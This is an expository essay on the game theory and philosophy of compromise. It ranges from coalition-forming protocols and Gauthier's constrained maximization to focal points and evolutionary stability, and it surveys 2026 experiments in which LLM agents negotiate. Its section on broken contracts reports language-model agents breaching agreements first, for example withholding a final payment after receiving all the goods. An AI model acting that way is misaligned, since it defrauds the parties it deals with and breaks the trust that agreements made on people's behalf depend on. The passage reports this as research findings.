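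Aknine and Shehory's general claim does hold in other circumstances. At the start of the talks, agent 1 wanted E6 and agent 2 wanted E1. Agent 1 would gain nothing by accepting E1, and agent 2 would lose by accepting E6. If each had only one chance to name an arrangement, and they had to name the same one to form a coalition, these opening demands would be an equilibrium with no coalition. It would rest on extreme demands, like the no-deal equilibrium in Nash's demand game. Agents in equilibrium can also fail to agree in the insist-or-yield game, and when three or more agents each name the coalition they want to join.

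Aknine and Shehory rely mainly on the 2004 simulations for the claim that yielding is in an agent's own interest. Their own experiments measured how much work the negotiation took. With ten agents and ten documents, for example, the agents evaluated 8,983 arrangements instead of the 45,927 they would have had to consider without information about how the tasks were related. This shows that the protocol saves computation, but not whether an agent that refused to concede would have done worse.

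### Language models usually reach a deal

Programmers gave these earlier agents explicit rules for conceding. Many newer agents run on large language models, which are trained on text and can negotiate in ordinary language. Nobody sets an α for them, so researchers have to observe how much they concede.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of LLM agents with bargaining theory. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and realised 95.4 percent of the possible gains.

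The models were slow, however, taking about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for agents in the theoretical equilibrium. Each agent's instructions specified how much value it lost with every round. After these losses, the models kept only 66.2 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds and may cost their owners almost nothing.

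Language models also reached most of the possible deals when neither side knew the other's limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over the prices of 600 products. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. When some price would benefit both sides, the models reached a deal between 86 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and its role. They lost far fewer of these deals than the 44 percent lost in the sealed-price equilibrium described earlier, though they could exchange up to ten rounds of offers and their limits had a different distribution.

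Agents that often reach agreement can still make poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes *AgenticPay*, a test with 160 bargaining tasks. Even the most successful model, a version of Claude, came close to a Pareto-optimal deal only 21.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 percent of the time. Only about 8 percent of the deals made by either of these two models were both nearly Pareto-optimal and reasonably even.

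Agents can still deadlock even when both make some concessions. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two agents bargain over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. In one run, with both instructed to be aggressive, they adjusted their claims but never made them compatible, so they ended with the fallback division. One run isn't enough to tell how common this is.

In the simulated talks among several parties in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), language-model agents with their built-in reasoning switched on ended without agreement in all 135 runs. With it switched off, they reached a negotiated ending in only one of 180 runs. Deals were possible under the same rules, since simple scripted agents reached them, as did the language-model agents in 141 of 180 runs after the researchers added a component they call a ledger. The near-universal agreement in two-party experiments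 therefore doesn't necessarily extend to larger groups.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies larger groups differently, using 2,400 episodes in which agents sort themselves into coalitions. It extends the hedonic game, a model in which agents care only about which coalition they belong to. A prompting method designed for the study made the groups more stable. Stability here refers to the groups, as in the kernel measurements, not to a strategy for dividing profit.

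### Which agents concede

In theory, the side that loses more by waiting should get less. Liang and Xu found a weaker form of this tendency. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the gains was about 13 percent, but the models gave it 40 percent. When the buyer was much more patient, its equilibrium share was about 91 percent, but it got 71 percent. In both cases, the models' split was closer to even than the equilibrium split. Patience mattered most of the four factors they compared, but all four together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares.

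The split of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40 percent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent when selling to other companies' models. Between models from the same company, the stronger one conceded less. GPT-5.2 gave up 35 percent when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini gave up 52 percent when selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 got its larger share partly by holding out for longer.

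An agent's instructions can change who concedes. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can tell its agent to bargain as if delay mattered little, even if the firm is in a hurry. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly.

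Conceding quickly did not help buyers in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues. They measured how far an agent moved from its current offer toward its limit in each round, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate as a buyer, 67 percent. At that rate, a buyer with a limit of $100 who had bid $60 would next bid about $87. Gemini got the smallest share of the gains, 24 percent, and completed the fewest deals. OpenAI's o3 gave up 47 percent of the gap per round as a buyer, got 47 percent of the gains and completed 98 percent of the possible deals.

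This result comes from a different situation than the finding it seems to contradict, that a lone compromiser does best. The agents in the 2004 simulations competed for places in coalitions, so a modest demand could win them a place that a rival would otherwise have taken. A buyer facing a single seller has no rival to displace. Fast concessions may not have caused the lost deals either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to end talks early. And o3 conceded faster than any other model when it was the seller. It had more room to concede because it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs.

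Training can make an agent compromise less or more. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then trained the models further, with rewards based on results against GPT-4.1, which restored many of the lost deals but reduced the models' share.

Qian and colleagues compared how language models and people played the same trading game. Three players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two could accept or refuse. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. The people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models made more generous offers, sometimes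 giving five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted them.

Programs written for the game did better than both, with 74 to 80 percent across its versions. They estimated what the others' chips were worth to them, proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves, and accepted any trade that left them better off. A single α does not allow this combination of demanding proposals and ready acceptance. But every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4o's generous offers would fare against these programs, or whether the programs would do as well among people who refuse unfair trades. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may trade differently.

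A concession helps an agent more if the agent gets something in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language-model agents formed early beliefs about what the other side valued and made offers based on them, but did not reliably do better on their own priorities. Requiring them to write down what they would give and ask for did not help. The agents could describe a single exchange but had trouble using it over several turns.

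### Capitulation and broken contracts

Some language-model agents capitulate, accepting less than they would get with no deal. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money, but the three least capable models still produced such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the most capable. Most of these errors came from the two models without built-in reasoning, usually because a buyer overestimated its revenue. An aggressive opponent can also make an agent capitulate. Bergemann and colleagues report that when no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a loss in 11.5 percent of its negotiations with o3.

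More capable models can make the same mistake when a contract is hard to value. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate catering contracts lasting several weeks. Ingredient prices could change, and food could spoil or get lost. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1 percent of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides. In one of the two most unpredictable environments, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

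A simple compromise strategy did better. Each side started with a high target and lowered it towards its fallback as the deadline approached. At time t, with a deadline of T, the target was

fallback + (opening target − fallback) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)),

where β sets how early the agent concedes. If the opening target is 100 and the fallback is 20, the target halfway to the deadline is 60 when β is 1. It is still 80 when β is 0.5, but only about 43 when β is 2. An agent accepted an offer that met its current target and otherwise proposed a contract just above it.

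This rule never knowingly accepts less than the fallback, and it makes concessions whether or not the other side has been persuasive. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many fallback values and plotted the best resulting contracts, but plotted the average result for each pair of language models. Still, the rule's results show that the two sides could reach contracts good for both without revealing their private information.

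Sajja and colleagues also tested whether agents would keep an agreement when they were free to break it, unlike the agents in the 2004 simulations. They gave the language models ready-made contracts and paired them with programs that complied as long as the other side did. The models broke the contract first in between 16 and 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and nothing in the game punished a breach at the end. When the researchers told them either not to break contracts first or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

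## Whether rationality itself requires compromise

On the usual economic definition, it was rational for the language models to break their catering contracts, because nothing punished them for it. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this definition was wrong, and that even a selfish agent has reason to compromise and keep its word.

Arguments of this kind can support the claim that rational agents will settle on some deal rather than none, or the claim that they will settle on a particular deal. In the insist-or-yield game, the first claim only rules out both agents insisting, while the second also determines who yields or whether they toss a coin. Two agents that accept only the first claim can still end with nothing, because each may expect the other to yield.

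### Gauthier on how much to concede

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) treats the choice of terms for cooperation as a bargaining problem. He argues that a rational person cannot expect others to accept worse terms than she would accept herself. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he turns this idea into a rule called minimax relative concession.

Bargainers begin by claiming as much as they could possibly have, as *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010), a blog commentary on the book, explains. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

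(claim − payoff from the deal) / (claim − fallback).

This is 0 for a party that gets everything it claimed and 1 for a party that gets only its fallback. Zeuthen's rule uses a similar ratio, but measures each side's loss from the other's current offer. Gauthier's argument has four premises:

1. Each party claims the most it could get without pushing anyone below their fallback.
2. The claims are incompatible, so someone must concede, and each party must suppose that there is a deal all rational parties would accept.
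3. A rational party will make a concession if it is no larger, in relative terms, than the largest one it thinks some rational party would make.
4. Nobody concedes more than the second and third premises require.

The bargainers therefore choose the deal that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Under any other deal, someone would have to concede more than anyone needs to.

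Suppose A and B will receive 100 sacks of grain if they can agree how to divide them, and none otherwise. Each wants as much grain as possible, but A can store only 50 sacks, so A claims 50 and B claims 100.

| Sacks for A and B | A's relative concession | B's relative concession |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 40 and 60 | 20% | 40% |
| 33.3 and 66.7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 25 and 75 | 50% | 25% |

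Gauthier's rule selects the third division. With two parties, it gives the same deal as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash bargaining solution is 50 sacks each, because that division has the largest product of the two parties' gains. In the insist-or-yield game, Gauthier's rule selects the coin toss, where each agent concedes a third of its claim. An agent that yields alone concedes two thirds.

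A could object that B gets twice as much grain only because B has a bigger barn. B never had a realistic prospect of getting all 100 sacks, so it is unclear why A should compensate B for giving up that claim. Ken Binmore criticised Gauthier for not deriving his rule from an account of how rational people would negotiate. In Rubinstein's game, equally patient bargainers reach an agreement close to the Nash solution when there is little delay between offers, so A could expect about 50 sacks.

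The economist Robert Sugden questioned whether rational bargaining has a single answer. In Nash's demand game, whenever two demands add up to exactly the whole and give both people something, each demand is a best reply to the other. So A has reason to accept a third of the grain only if B will insist on two thirds, and B has reason to insist only if A will accept.

Gauthier can reply that he means an imaginary bargain between ideally rational people. They know their own abilities and interests, but none is a more skilful negotiator than the others, and none can exploit advantages that existing institutions have given them. In his book, he also forbids them to improve their position beforehand by making others worse off. These conditions remove many reasons for a lopsided deal, but they don't explain why the parties should equalise relative concessions instead of maximising the product of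 their gains, since both rules treat the parties alike.

The argument doesn't establish the weaker claim either, because the second premise already assumes that rational parties expect to find an acceptable deal. In the equilibrium where each agent insists half the time, neither has to expect to find one.

With more than two parties, Gauthier's rule has the same weakness as the Nash solution, because it ignores what smaller groups could do. In the earlier example with an empty core, it too selects equal shares, even though any pair could get more by making their own deal.

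### Gauthier on keeping agreements

Agreeing on terms is not enough if each party can gain by breaking them. In an example from Gauthier's lecture, ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to everyone in the group. If all pay, each gains $5 overall. But each person is $4 better off not paying, whatever the others do.

Gauthier's solution is a disposition he calls constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer keeps to fair, mutually beneficial terms when it expects the others to do so, even if it could gain by cheating. Otherwise, it does whatever brings it the most. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever brings it the most. Gauthier argues for constrained maximization as follows:

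1. People can often tell how someone else is disposed to act.
2. Constrained maximizers cooperate with those they recognise as constrained maximizers, and not with others.
3. A constrained maximizer therefore gets chances to cooperate that a straightforward maximizer does not.
4. If those chances are worth more than the gains from cheating, a selfish person should choose to become a constrained maximizer.

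This argument does not depend on reputation. Gauthier applies it even to someone who will face such a choice only once.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how reliable people's judgments of one another must be. In the version used earlier, each person gets 6 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 7 and the silent partner 0. Suppose that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and stay silent. Otherwise, both confess. A constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts that person with probability q. The average payoffs are then

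- 1 + 5rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximizer, and
- 1 + 6rq for a straightforward maximizer.

Constrained maximization does better if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(5r), where p is the chance that constrained maximizers recognise one another, q is the chance that they trust the wrong person, and r is their share of the population. If they make up half the population, p must be more than 1.4 times q. If they make up only 2 percent, p must be more than 11 times q. Constrained maximizers can therefore do well once they are common but have difficulty becoming established.

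One objection is that a person would do better by pretending to be cooperative and cheating at the last moment, which would get them 7 instead of 6. Gauthier accepts that pretending is sometimes the rational policy, but denies that it always is. Other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great.

Binmore objected that Gauthier assumes people can bind themselves to a way of acting and let others see that they have done so. People with both abilities are no longer in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because they can make a visible commitment before they choose, much like Schelling's house buyer. Standard theory already accepts that such commitments can benefit the people who make them. Programs that can read each other's code may have both abilities, as discussed later, but people have them only to a limited extent.

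Other critics accept that the disposition to cooperate benefits the person who has it, but deny that acting on it is rational. Once the other suspect has stayed silent, confessing would still bring 7 instead of 6. Gauthier answers that the choice to become a cooperator is "the egoist's last act as an egoist." From then on, the person no longer decides each case by what would benefit them most. This explains why a selfish person might want to change, but critics can still say that the person has a good reason to become someone who acts irrationally.

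Sugden pointed out that Gauthier had not proved that constrained maximization is best in all conditions. Gauthier's conclusion depends on how well real people can read one another and how many already cooperate, and he supported his views on both with informal speculation. His argument is therefore partly a prediction about society, although he presented it as an account of perfectly rational agents.

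Constrained maximization also doesn't determine the terms of a deal. If A will cooperate only on the Nash division of the grain and B only on Gauthier's, both can be constrained maximizers and still end with nothing.

By 1993, Gauthier had stopped defending several of the book's main claims. In later essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he wrote that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken and that one based on "Pareto-optimality and cooperation" should replace it. On this view, rational people do their part in a Pareto-optimal outcome, so Gauthier no longer has to show that becoming such a person is in one's interest. But this gives up the most ambitious part of his original project, persuading an egoist on the egoist's own terms. The standard also needs another rule to choose among deals in the insist-or-yield game, because all of them are Pareto-optimal.

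### Focal points

Schelling argued that bargainers often settle on a deal because it stands out. Such a deal, called a focal point, could be an equal split, a round number, the terms of a previous contract, or a border that follows a river. Payoffs alone do not give bargainers an obvious place to stop conceding, but a focal point does. Each side can expect the other to notice it and to expect the same in return. A side that conceded more would have no obvious place to stop next. Each therefore has reason to hold out for the focal point and to accept it.

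In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling reported asking 40 people to play Nash's demand game over $100 without communicating. Although nearly every split of the full $100 is an equilibrium, 36 people claimed $50.

The result shows that focal points can predict what people do, but they may not give a rational agent a reason to do it. In a 1975 paper on coordination, Gauthier discussed two people who want to meet at one of two railway stations. They don't care which, but both know that one station is busier. He denied that this fact alone gives either of them a reason to go there, because it doesn't affect their payoffs.

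Gauthier instead suggested that they see their choice as whether to look for the station that stands out or to ignore what stands out and pick at random. Suppose meeting is worth 5 to each. If both look for the station that stands out, they are sure to meet. If either picks at random, they meet half the time, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. Seen this way, both do best when both look for the station that stands out.

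This restatement doesn't fully solve the problem. If both people ignore what stands out, neither can gain by changing alone, so ignoring it is also an equilibrium. They still need a reason to expect each other to choose the better equilibrium. They must also agree on which station stands out, and they cannot work that out from the payoffs.

A more practical defence is that a theory of rationality should not leave its followers worse off than people who have never heard of it. Ordinary travellers would go to the busier station and meet. If they followed a theory in which busyness didn't count, they would miss each other half the time. Once one traveller expects the other at a certain station, going there is the best reply by any standard. A focal point therefore gives someone a reason to choose it if they expect others to respond to it, but rationality alone doesn't create that expectation.

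Bargaining is harder than meeting at a station because each side wants a different deal to stand out. In the grain example, A can argue for equal numbers of sacks and B for equal relative concessions. The students at Bilkent University faced a similar conflict between an equal split and the customary one.

Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, explains why an equal split is usually easier to follow than other conventions. A custom of giving one side two thirds is useless unless both already know which side that is. But he adds that a general habit of splitting disputes equally would reward people for creating them. Someone could claim a third of a neighbour's land and get a sixth, so the convention works only if people already agree on what is open to dispute.

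### Reasoning from similarity

Suppose the two agents in the insist-or-yield game know that they think alike. Each could reason as follows:

1. The other agent has the same problem as I do and reasons in the same way.
2. Whatever I decide, it will probably decide the same.
3. If I insist, we will probably both get 0, and if I yield, we will probably both get 2.
4. I should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out.
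5. So I should yield.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It doesn't require the agents to be identical. If there is an 80 percent chance that the other agent makes the same choice, an agent that insists gets 0.6 on average (0.2 × 3), while one that yields gets 1.8 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1). Yielding is better whenever the chance that both make the same choice is above 50 percent.

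The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed the concept of a dependency equilibrium for such cases. The agents share a belief about how likely each combination of actions is, and each agent judges an action by what the others would probably do given that it takes that action. The belief is a dependency equilibrium if no agent would ever take an action that it judges worse than another.

Suppose both suspects in the prisoner's dilemma believe there is a 99 percent chance that both will stay silent and a 1 percent chance that both will confess. If one stays silent, so does the other, and each gets 6. If one confesses, so does the other, and each gets 1, so silence is the better choice. The example includes a small chance of confessing because a suspect cannot work out what the other would do given an action that has no chance of happening. Spohn's definition of a dependency equilibrium lets this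 chance shrink to zero, so joint silence qualifies.

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Any combination of definite actions that leaves nobody worse off than some Nash equilibrium would is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the agents almost certainly carry out the combination, but if any agent does something else, the others act as in the Nash equilibrium. An agent that departed from the combination could then expect no more than its Nash payoff, so it has no reason to depart.

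The theorem shows that compromise can be rational, but not that rationality requires it. In the insist-or-yield game, joint yielding is a dependency equilibrium because it gives each agent 2, more than the 1.5 they average when each insists half the time. But every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the lopsided deals and the equilibrium in which the agents fail to agree a quarter of the time.

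Some dependency equilibria are even more wasteful. Suppose A and B both believe that the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 50% | 25% |
| **A yields** | 25% | 0% |

When A insists, B yields a third of the time, so insisting is worth 1 to A on average. When A yields, B always insists, so yielding is also worth 1. The same is true for B. Neither agent has a better option, yet they end with no deal half the time. Spohn's definition requires only that the agents' choices make sense given the connection they believe in, not that they expect their choices to match.

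The theorem also doesn't show that agents have evidence for the beliefs it assumes. Treutlein proves that only Nash equilibria remain if the agents' actions are independent. He also thinks it is too restrictive to assume that all agents share the same beliefs about one another's actions when they have no way, such as repeated dealings, to arrive at those beliefs.

Causal decision theorists reject the fourth step of the argument from similarity. They think an agent should judge an action by what it would cause, not by what it would reveal. Nothing A does now can change B's choice. If B is going to yield, A gets 3 by insisting and 2 by yielding, so if A has become confident that both will yield, A should insist. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, confessing is better by 1 whatever the other suspect does.

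Defenders of the argument reply that two identical programs that reason causally will both confess and get 1 each, while two that treat their choices as evidence will get 6 each. Causal decision theorists answer that the programs in the second pair are luckier in their partners, and that either one would have got 7 by confessing while the other stayed silent. The defenders say this could never have happened, because the programs are identical. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about which possibilities an agent should consider when it chooses. But Treutlein notes that some versions of causal decision theory, including one of Spohn's, also recommend cooperation between identical programs.

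Even if the argument from similarity is sound, it is hard to apply when the parties' positions differ. In the grain example, A and B could both decide to "ask for what is fair" and mean different divisions. If A chooses the standard of fairness that favours A, that is evidence that B will choose the one that favours B, in which case they will fail to agree. Similarity is therefore a reason not to choose a standard out of self-interest, but it doesn't determine which standard to use. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a focal point, but agreement would then depend again on what the agents expect each other to notice.

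### Usher's case for experience

Usher doubts that any theory of this kind can explain why people reach agreement. He examines models based on fairness, on a series of concessions and on a fixed procedure for making offers. Each identifies a specific deal, but only under assumptions so unlike real negotiations that he thinks the models give people less reason to expect agreement. He thinks confidence in bargaining should come from experience instead.

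Usher argues that people who accept a deal because it is fair are no longer acting from self-interest alone. If both sides already know the fair division, they also have nothing left to bargain about. He complains that Zeuthen's model divides the gains according to the harm from a conflict that never happens, and doesn't explain when the talks would break down. In Rubinstein's game, the bargainers can say only "I offer", "yes" and "no", each at a set time, whereas real negotiators interrupt, plead and threaten.

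The predictions can also be sensitive to unrealistic details. Usher considers two bargainers, one who discounts the future at 9 percent a year and another at 1 percent. The less patient bargainer would get 10 percent of the pie if they could go on making offers forever, but about 37 percent if someone would impose an equal split in the eighth year.

Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, illustrate Usher's point about fairness. They obtain a single solution for a class of games that includes Nash's demand game, but only by assuming that people have a natural tendency to cooperate. They also assume that people consider a deal fair if everyone is about equally aggravated at not getting the whole amount. These assumptions may describe people well, but they don't show that a selfish agent would have to act this way.

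Usher's criticism is most damaging to the claim that rationality requires a particular deal. Self-interest alone does not supply what each theory needs: a standard for comparing concessions in Gauthier's, a deal that both sides find conspicuous in Schelling's, and, for superrational agents, some way to know which choices count as the same.

The claim that some compromise is rational is easier to defend, but it holds only under certain conditions. Gauthier argues that a selfish person has good reason to become cooperative if cooperators are common enough and can recognise one another. On Schelling's account, each side has a reason to accept a conspicuous deal if it expects the other to do the same. According to the argument from similarity, yielding can be rational if the agents' choices are closely linked and one accepts such links as a reason to act. People can learn from experience whether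 many of these conditions hold, so experience complements the theories as well as competing with them.

Usher points out, however, that bargaining sometimes fails, and suggests that people can make small bargains but not large ones. If they could reliably settle everything by negotiation, he argues, societies would not need property rights. He therefore criticises the Supreme Court of Canada for relying on negotiation in its 1998 opinion on whether Quebec could secede. The court in effect made compromise a constitutional duty, although nobody could be sure the parties would reach one. People's long record of agreeing on prices and wages is weak evidence that they could agree on how to divide a country.

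## When a strategy of compromise resists exploitation

If an agent always yields, anyone who knows this has a reason to insist on their own terms, so always yielding is not a stable strategy. A self-interested agent that wants the benefits of compromise needs protection from exploitation. It can let a public signal decide who yields, compromise only with agents like itself, refuse some unfair offers, or make its concessions depend on the other side's commitments. Each method requires something that is not part of the basic game.

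### Public signals and taking turns

Suppose A and B both watch a coin toss before they choose. If it lands heads, A insists and B yields, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Neither gains by breaking this rule, since the agent whose turn it is to insist gets 3 and would get 2 by yielding, while the other gets 1 and would get 0 by insisting. Each averages 2, and they never fail to agree. Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974 and called it a correlated equilibrium.

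The coin toss described earlier took place after both agents had yielded, so someone had to make the loser accept the result. Here the toss comes first and needs no enforcement, because the loser can do no better than yield to someone who is about to insist. The agents don't need a trusted person to toss the coin either. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that players could all use the same natural source of randomness, such as a published temperature reading.

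The agents must still agree on which signal to follow and what it means. If the signal made A insist 90 percent of the time, A would average 2.8 and B 1.2, and both would still do best to obey it. Once the agents settle on a signal, it prevents a breakdown, but they may first disagree about the odds. Equal odds have the advantage of being an obvious choice.

Agents that meet repeatedly can instead take turns insisting. If A insists in odd rounds and B in even ones, each round is an equilibrium by itself, so neither gains by deviating, however little it cares about the future. They can then dispute only who insists first. If a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 as much, the agent that insists first averages 2.05 per round and the other 1.95. If it is worth half as much, they average 2.33 and 1.67.

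Both agents could also yield in every round, but this requires patience. Suppose that an agent that insists must then yield to the other in every later round. By insisting once, it gains 1 immediately, since it gets 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 in each later round, since it gets 1 instead of 2. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) now, so insisting doesn't pay if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2.

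The punishment is credible because the punisher gets 3 and the offender can do no better than yield. If both agents instead went back to insisting half the time, the offender would lose only 0.5 per round, and δ would have to be at least 2/3 to deter exploitation.

Permanent punishment is harsh on an agent that insists by mistake. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter insisting if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. A single round is never enough for an agent that discounts the future at all, because losing 1 later matters less than gaining 1 now.

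Tomasik draws similar advice from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The successful programs never defected first, but they answered defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. Tomasik recommends offering to compromise first and withdrawing help for a while if the other side does not respond in kind. This works only if the parties expect to meet again and can see what the other did. Even then, compromise is not guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for A to insist in every round and B to always yield.

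### Which strategies survive in a population

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice cannot punish each other in this way. But agents that do badly may die out or copy more successful ones, so one can ask which strategies would survive. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy S evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of the following holds:

- S earns more against S than T does.
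- S and T earn the same against S, but S earns more against T than T earns against itself.

When nearly everyone uses S, a few newcomers using T will do worse and disappear. Requiring newcomers to do worse is stricter than the test for a stable strategy, which allows them to do equally well.

In the insist-or-yield game, an agent that insists will spread among agents that always yield, because it gets 3 against them and they get 2 against each other. An agent that yields will spread among agents that always insist, because it gets 1 against them and they get 0 against each other. The only evolutionarily stable strategy is to insist half the time. Evolution therefore leads to the same waste as the mixed equilibrium.

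Tomasik shows that a more selective strategy can do better. He uses the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for something worth 2, and losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by 4. Hawks fight and Doves do not. He adds a third type, the Own-cooperator, which fights Hawks and Doves but shares with its own kind. The table shows the average payoff to the animal in each row.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against an Own-cooperator |
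|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Own-cooperator** | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In a population of Own-cooperators, each gets 1, while a Hawk would get −1 and a Dove 0, so the strategy is evolutionarily stable. It can also spread from small numbers. Without Own-cooperators, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, and everyone averages 0.5. A rare Own-cooperator also averages 0.5 against this mix, but gets 1 whenever it meets another of its kind. Gauthier's constrained maximizers found it harder to become established because they sometimes trusted the wrong person. Tomasik's table assumes that Own-cooperators never make this mistake.

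The strategy is vulnerable to mimics. Suppose some animals look like Own-cooperators but always fight. An Own-cooperator that is fooled gives way, so the mimic gets 2, which is more than the 1 that Own-cooperators get from each other. If Own-cooperators detect a mimic with probability d and fight it when they do, the mimic averages

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is less than 1 only if d is more than 1/3. Own-cooperators must therefore detect more than a third of mimics, without ever mistaking one of their own for a mimic. If the loser of a fight lost only 2, they would have to detect more than half.

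Deception may also help explain why real animals fight. Tomasik imagines two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. They could take 50 each and avoid injury. But judging who would win may be harder than fighting to find out, and each seal has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Tomasik also suggests that peaceful settlements may be more common than they seem, since many animals scare off rivals by showing their size.

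In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), Peyton Young considered two groups, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in random pairs to play Nash's demand game. Each person looks at a sample of the other group's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best against it, though occasionally someone makes a mistake.

Any exact split can become a custom, but mistakes upset some customs more easily than others. Suppose landlords usually get 0.8 and tenants 0.2. If more than 1.25 percent of the tenants in a landlord's sample asked for 0.21, the landlord would do better to ask for 0.79 than to risk getting nothing by asking for 0.8. A tenant would do better to ask for 0.19 only if more than 5 percent of the landlords in the tenant's sample asked for 0.81. The custom therefore tends to move towards an equal split, where both thresholds are 2 percent.

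Young proved that the custom is almost always near the Nash bargaining solution when mistakes are very rare, people can choose among closely spaced demands, and both groups are equally well informed. If one group sees larger samples, it gets more. If people sometimes switch groups, the result is an equal split. The calculation resembles Nash's smoothing argument, but people in Young's model don't need to know how much the other side values anything.

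Tore Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) compares obstinate agents, who always make the same demand, with responsive agents, who adapt to their opponent. When everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favours obstinate agents who demand half. If everyone demands half, an agent who always demands any other share earns less, and a responsive agent takes the half that remains, so it does no better.

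Responsive agents can, however, allow greedy ones to do well. If responsive agents made up more than five sevenths of the population and the rest demanded half the pie, an agent that asked for 0.7 of it would average more than half. In the simplest case, the strategy that survives asks for a moderate share and does not yield. Responsive agents have a better chance of surviving when the size of the pie varies, because an agent with a fixed demand will then sometimes ask for more than is available.

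### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent that never accepts less than half loses every deal with someone who insists on slightly more than half. A milder policy is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them.

In the earlier example, an agent that considers half of $10 fair accepts a demand for $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. In general, if the proposer demands k dollars, where k is more than 5, and both get nothing after a refusal, the responder must accept with a probability below 5/k. The proposer then expects less than the $5 it would get from an even split.

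| Proposer would keep | Responder accepts less than | Responder's average at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% of the time | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The forum post *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* proposes a stricter policy, in which an AI insists on fairness whatever happens, so that nobody has a reason to develop better ways of exploiting it. A commenter replied that random refusal discourages this just as well while still allowing some deals between agents whose ideas of fairness differ slightly.

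If someone offers $4, a self-interested responder would rather accept it than get nothing, so the threat to refuse is not credible unless the responder has bound itself to refuse or has a reputation to protect.

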